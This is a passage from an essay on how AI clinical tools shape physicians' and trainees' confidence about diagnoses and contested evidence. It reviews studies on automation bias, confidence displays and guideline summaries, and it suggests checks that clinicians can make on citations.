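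A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students were more likely than the physicians to be what Xu and colleagues call "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. But this label can also fit people who ignore the AI. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time without help has a 78% chance of getting both of any two cases wrong. If the AI is also wrong on those two, the physician may look deferential without having deferred. This helps explain why the deferential physicians had lower scores before they saw any AI advice.

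Confidence changed differently in lay people and physicians. DHInsights reports that lay people who read explanations often became more confident whether or not the AI was right. Physicians' confidence rose by about 3.5 percentage points with written explanations, but it also matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The 153 physicians were divided among four kinds of advice, with about 38 in each group, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

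Even the closer match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy concerns diagnosis. A physician can judge well how often she recognises a rash correctly and still not know that two guidelines disagree about how to treat it.

The persuasive effect may come partly from how models write. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) conjectures that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces the explanation most likely to follow from that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the model was close to choosing a different one.

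### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool could warn clinicians by displaying its confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), researchers varied the confidence that a breast cancer tool displayed. When the displayed confidence was low, participants trusted the tool less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. High confidence slightly raised their trust.

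Readers benefit from slowing down when the software reports uncertainty. But if a tool reports 95% confidence that the question of lower doses for vasculitis is unresolved, a hurried reader might take the "95%" as support for them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate display. The trial randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, physicians saw ChatGPT's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. They could not tell from the colours whether the model might have misread the case or whether the trials behind its advice disagreed.

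Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation instead. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, they compared three explanation formats against no AI support across 2,020 assessments by radiologists. They too measured whether the diagnosis was right.

No published trial appears to have varied how a tool displays disagreement between studies. Suppose that in such a trial, 80% of clinicians who read a warning correctly describe the contested questions as open, but 70% also describe the settled questions as open. The warning would have made them more doubtful in general but helped them very little in telling contested questions from settled ones.

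### What clinicians report about their own certainty

Interviews can show how a tool changes clinicians' confidence, but they can't measure whether clinicians are right about the evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 general practice trainees in Germany between March and June 2026. The trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI in Amboss, a medical reference product.

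Eleven trainees said AI reduced their uncertainty, often by agreeing with what they already thought. Nine described a false sense of security, because an answer could sound certain and still be wrong or incomplete. Five trainees reported both, feeling reassured but suspecting that the reassurance was not fully justified.

AI could also make trainees less certain. Four trainees said it suggested more tests than the patient probably needed, and four said patients arrived with worries from using chatbots. Two thought vague questions made the uncertainty worse. Some of this doubt may be useful, such as when a tool suggests a disease the trainee had forgotten. But a long list of rare diseases can lead to unnecessary tests and gives the doctor no information about the strength of the evidence.

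One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Fourteen of the 17 trainees said the decision remained with the physician, although three admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. People often can't tell how much advice has influenced them, so more than three could have been strongly influenced. The trainees had also volunteered from a group of 48 the researchers contacted, and all 17 used AI.

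*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how false reassurance might arise. It follows a clinician through deciding to consult AI, framing the question, reading the answer and acting on it. The example is a trainee in emergency medicine whose young patient has recurrent fevers, a rash and joint pains that move around the body.

When a case makes clinicians uncomfortable, they normally watch more closely and may stop to think or ask for help. A fluent answer from an AI system can remove the discomfort without resolving the question. A colleague might have looked doubtful or asked why the clinician had ruled out another disease, but a chatbot rarely challenges the user this way. Clinicians also tend to consult AI on problems outside their expertise, where they are least able to notice a mistake. Hunton and colleagues base this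 account on earlier research into clinical reasoning and did not test it in an experiment.

Rahdari and colleagues observed 12 clinicians working through complex written cases. The clinicians often gave the language model plenty of detail, but then scanned its answer for one confirming phrase and moved on. Anyone who read ChatGPT's tenecteplase answer this way could miss the concern about bleeding.

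The clinicians also disliked probabilistic language, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use "may" and "probably" to convey degrees of certainty. Rahdari and colleagues let seven clinicians use the model as they wished. The other five first wrote a note to a specialist, as they might in ordinary work, then gave that note to the model, and they engaged more deeply. Visual displays also made the reasoning easier for clinicians to inspect and criticise. The study had only twelve participants, so these ideas still need to be tested on a larger group.

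Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied treatment decisions for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can lower blood pressure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, but the evidence is incomplete on how much fluid to give and how early to start the drugs. The researchers interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on complex cases using several AI displays.

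In one display, the doctor chose a plan and saw the predicted risk that the patient would need a second drug, along with how often similar patients had received that plan. Across the displays, some information led doctors to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, and other information helped them settle on a plan.

Showing how often doctors choose each plan is close to telling the reader that a question is contested. But it can mislead, because the display would show near-unanimity if doctors all followed a practice that rested on weak evidence, as they did with flecainide after heart attacks.

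### Do summaries launder uncertainty?

Jordan Schneider, a trainee physician in New York, argues in Sensible Medicine's *Guidelines, LLMs, and the Laundering of Uncertainty* that the problem is older than AI. He writes that a guideline committee reduces conflicting research to one recommendation. The reader sees neither the conflicts nor the committee's choices, so the recommendation looks more certain than the research behind it. Clinicians may then give it more weight than an individual patient's circumstances. An AI tool can condense the guideline further by summarising it.

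Schneider's example is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors once tried to restore the normal rhythm in everyone. In 2002 the AFFIRM trial found that controlling the heart rate worked about as well and could avoid some side effects of the rhythm drugs. Schneider writes that restoring the rhythm early with ablation, a procedure that destroys the tissue causing the problem, now appears better in many cases. A doctor who had learned each approach as settled fact would have had to change their mind twice.

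Schneider largely accepts the objection that doctors have always relied on summaries. No physician can know every field as a researcher does. A systematic review takes more than a year on average, and the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence found that physicians ask many questions outside their own specialty. Without a current summary, they would have to answer most of those questions from an older one or guess.

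Schneider makes two critical claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that summaries lose uncertainty. Tests of language models support this, because the models in MedEvidence seldom chose "uncertain effect" even when Cochrane reviewers had. Human writers lose uncertainty too. Cochrane reviews, for example, have overstated non-significant results. But a summary can keep the uncertainty. A guideline panel that uses GRADE publishes its certainty rating beside the recommendation, so the uncertainty is lost only if a later writer or language model omits the rating or a hurried reader skips it.

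The second claim is that readers end up too certain. The German trainees' false security and the clinicians who stopped at one confirming phrase both fit it. Neither study compared what clinicians believed with what the evidence supported, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

The reply has better experimental support, at least for decisions. Physicians in NOHARM wrote better plans when they could use AI. But the study's conventional resources included internet searches and reference works, so it compared one kind of summary with another. It does not show how well physicians would have done if they had read the original studies, which few could have finished in the time available.

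Both sides could be right, because a summary can improve the average decision and still give doctors a false idea of how well the evidence supports it. Schneider also suspects that doctors follow guidelines for fear of lawsuits, in which case some follow a recommendation they know is weak. Researchers can't infer what those doctors believe from what they prescribe. The sensible response is to keep the certainty rating attached to the conclusion at every step. Sending doctors back to the full literature would take far more time and might not improve their decisions.

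### Trainees' skills and patients' choices

Schneider wants medical schools to spend more time teaching students to appraise studies, and objects to shorter courses that cut preclinical teaching. The trainees in Germany had similar worries. Eleven of the 17 feared a loss of critical thinking, eight a loss of factual knowledge, and four a loss of research skills or of the broad learning that comes from reading whole chapters. Ten also said AI helped them learn, and one thought it led doctors to read about subjects they would not otherwise have researched.

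These are predictions by people early in their careers, and nobody in the study took an appraisal test. A proper test would have two groups of trainees assess the same flawed trial at the start and end of a year, with only one group using AI in between. A decline in the skill would matter a good deal because nine of the German trainees checked AI answers against their own medical knowledge, which works less well the less they know.

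Hunton and colleagues suggest that supervisors ask trainees why they consulted AI and what they included in their question. When the evidence is contested, a supervisor could also ask, "Which study would change your mind?" A trainee who has read only a conclusion will struggle to answer. These questions take little time, but nobody has shown that they improve how trainees appraise evidence.

What doctors believe about the evidence also affects what they can tell patients. If the first doctor in the vasculitis example tells her patient that the lower dose saves lives, the patient has little reason to ask about the alternative. The second doctor can explain that the effect on deaths is unknown and ask how much the side effects matter to the patient. Both patients may leave with the same prescription, but only the second has had a real choice. No study appears to have traced how an AI answer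 given to a doctor on contested evidence affects what the patient understands.

Patients also bring AI answers to appointments. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the skin study from one of the universities involved, describes a patient who is convinced of a wrong answer before the appointment. The doctor has to both make a diagnosis and change the patient's mind. This is harder when the evidence is contested, because the doctor's honest answer is "we don't know" and the patient has already read a confident one.

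### Checks that readers can make

Twelve of the German trainees checked AI answers against guidelines or reference works they trusted, and only six opened the sources the AI cited. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower.

Opening a citation can reveal that the paper does not support the sentence citing it. Doing so would have helped with OpenEvidence's miscarriage answer, which relied on research that did not apply to the question. But few clinicians have time to open every citation. In Lotan and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence returned about 33 references per prompt, which would take more than half an hour to check at one minute each.

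Checking a few references at random is not very effective. If three of 33 references fail to support the answer, a clinician who opens three has about a 26% chance of finding at least one that fails. It is better to open the reference cited for the sentence that would change the treatment and look for the patients, the dose and the confidence interval.

A clinician can look for trials that the tool left out by asking for studies that reached a different conclusion, but this can also make settled evidence look contested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 questions are contested, and the request produces a contrary study for 27 of those and for 42 of the 70 settled ones. Only 39% of the questions with a contrary study (27 of 69) would be contested, so the clinician would still have to judge the study's quality. Finding no contrary study would be more informative, because only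 10% of the questions without one (3 of 31) would be contested. No published trial appears to have measured the real rates or tested whether opening citations improves clinicians' knowledge of the evidence.

Forming an opinion before reading the AI's answer is the only habit discussed here with experimental evidence, and the results are mixed. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and others see the suggestion first. After two rounds of decisions, the groups' accuracy did not differ. But participants who saw the AI's suggestion first tended to defer to it more. Among physicians, the largest increase in deference, 19 percentage points, came with written explanations.

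A clinician could adapt this habit to contested evidence. Before asking the AI system, she would write down how certain she thinks the evidence is and what would change her mind. If the answer makes her more certain, she can look for the study that justifies the change. She should leave her own view out of her question, because Lopez and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a clinician's mistakes.
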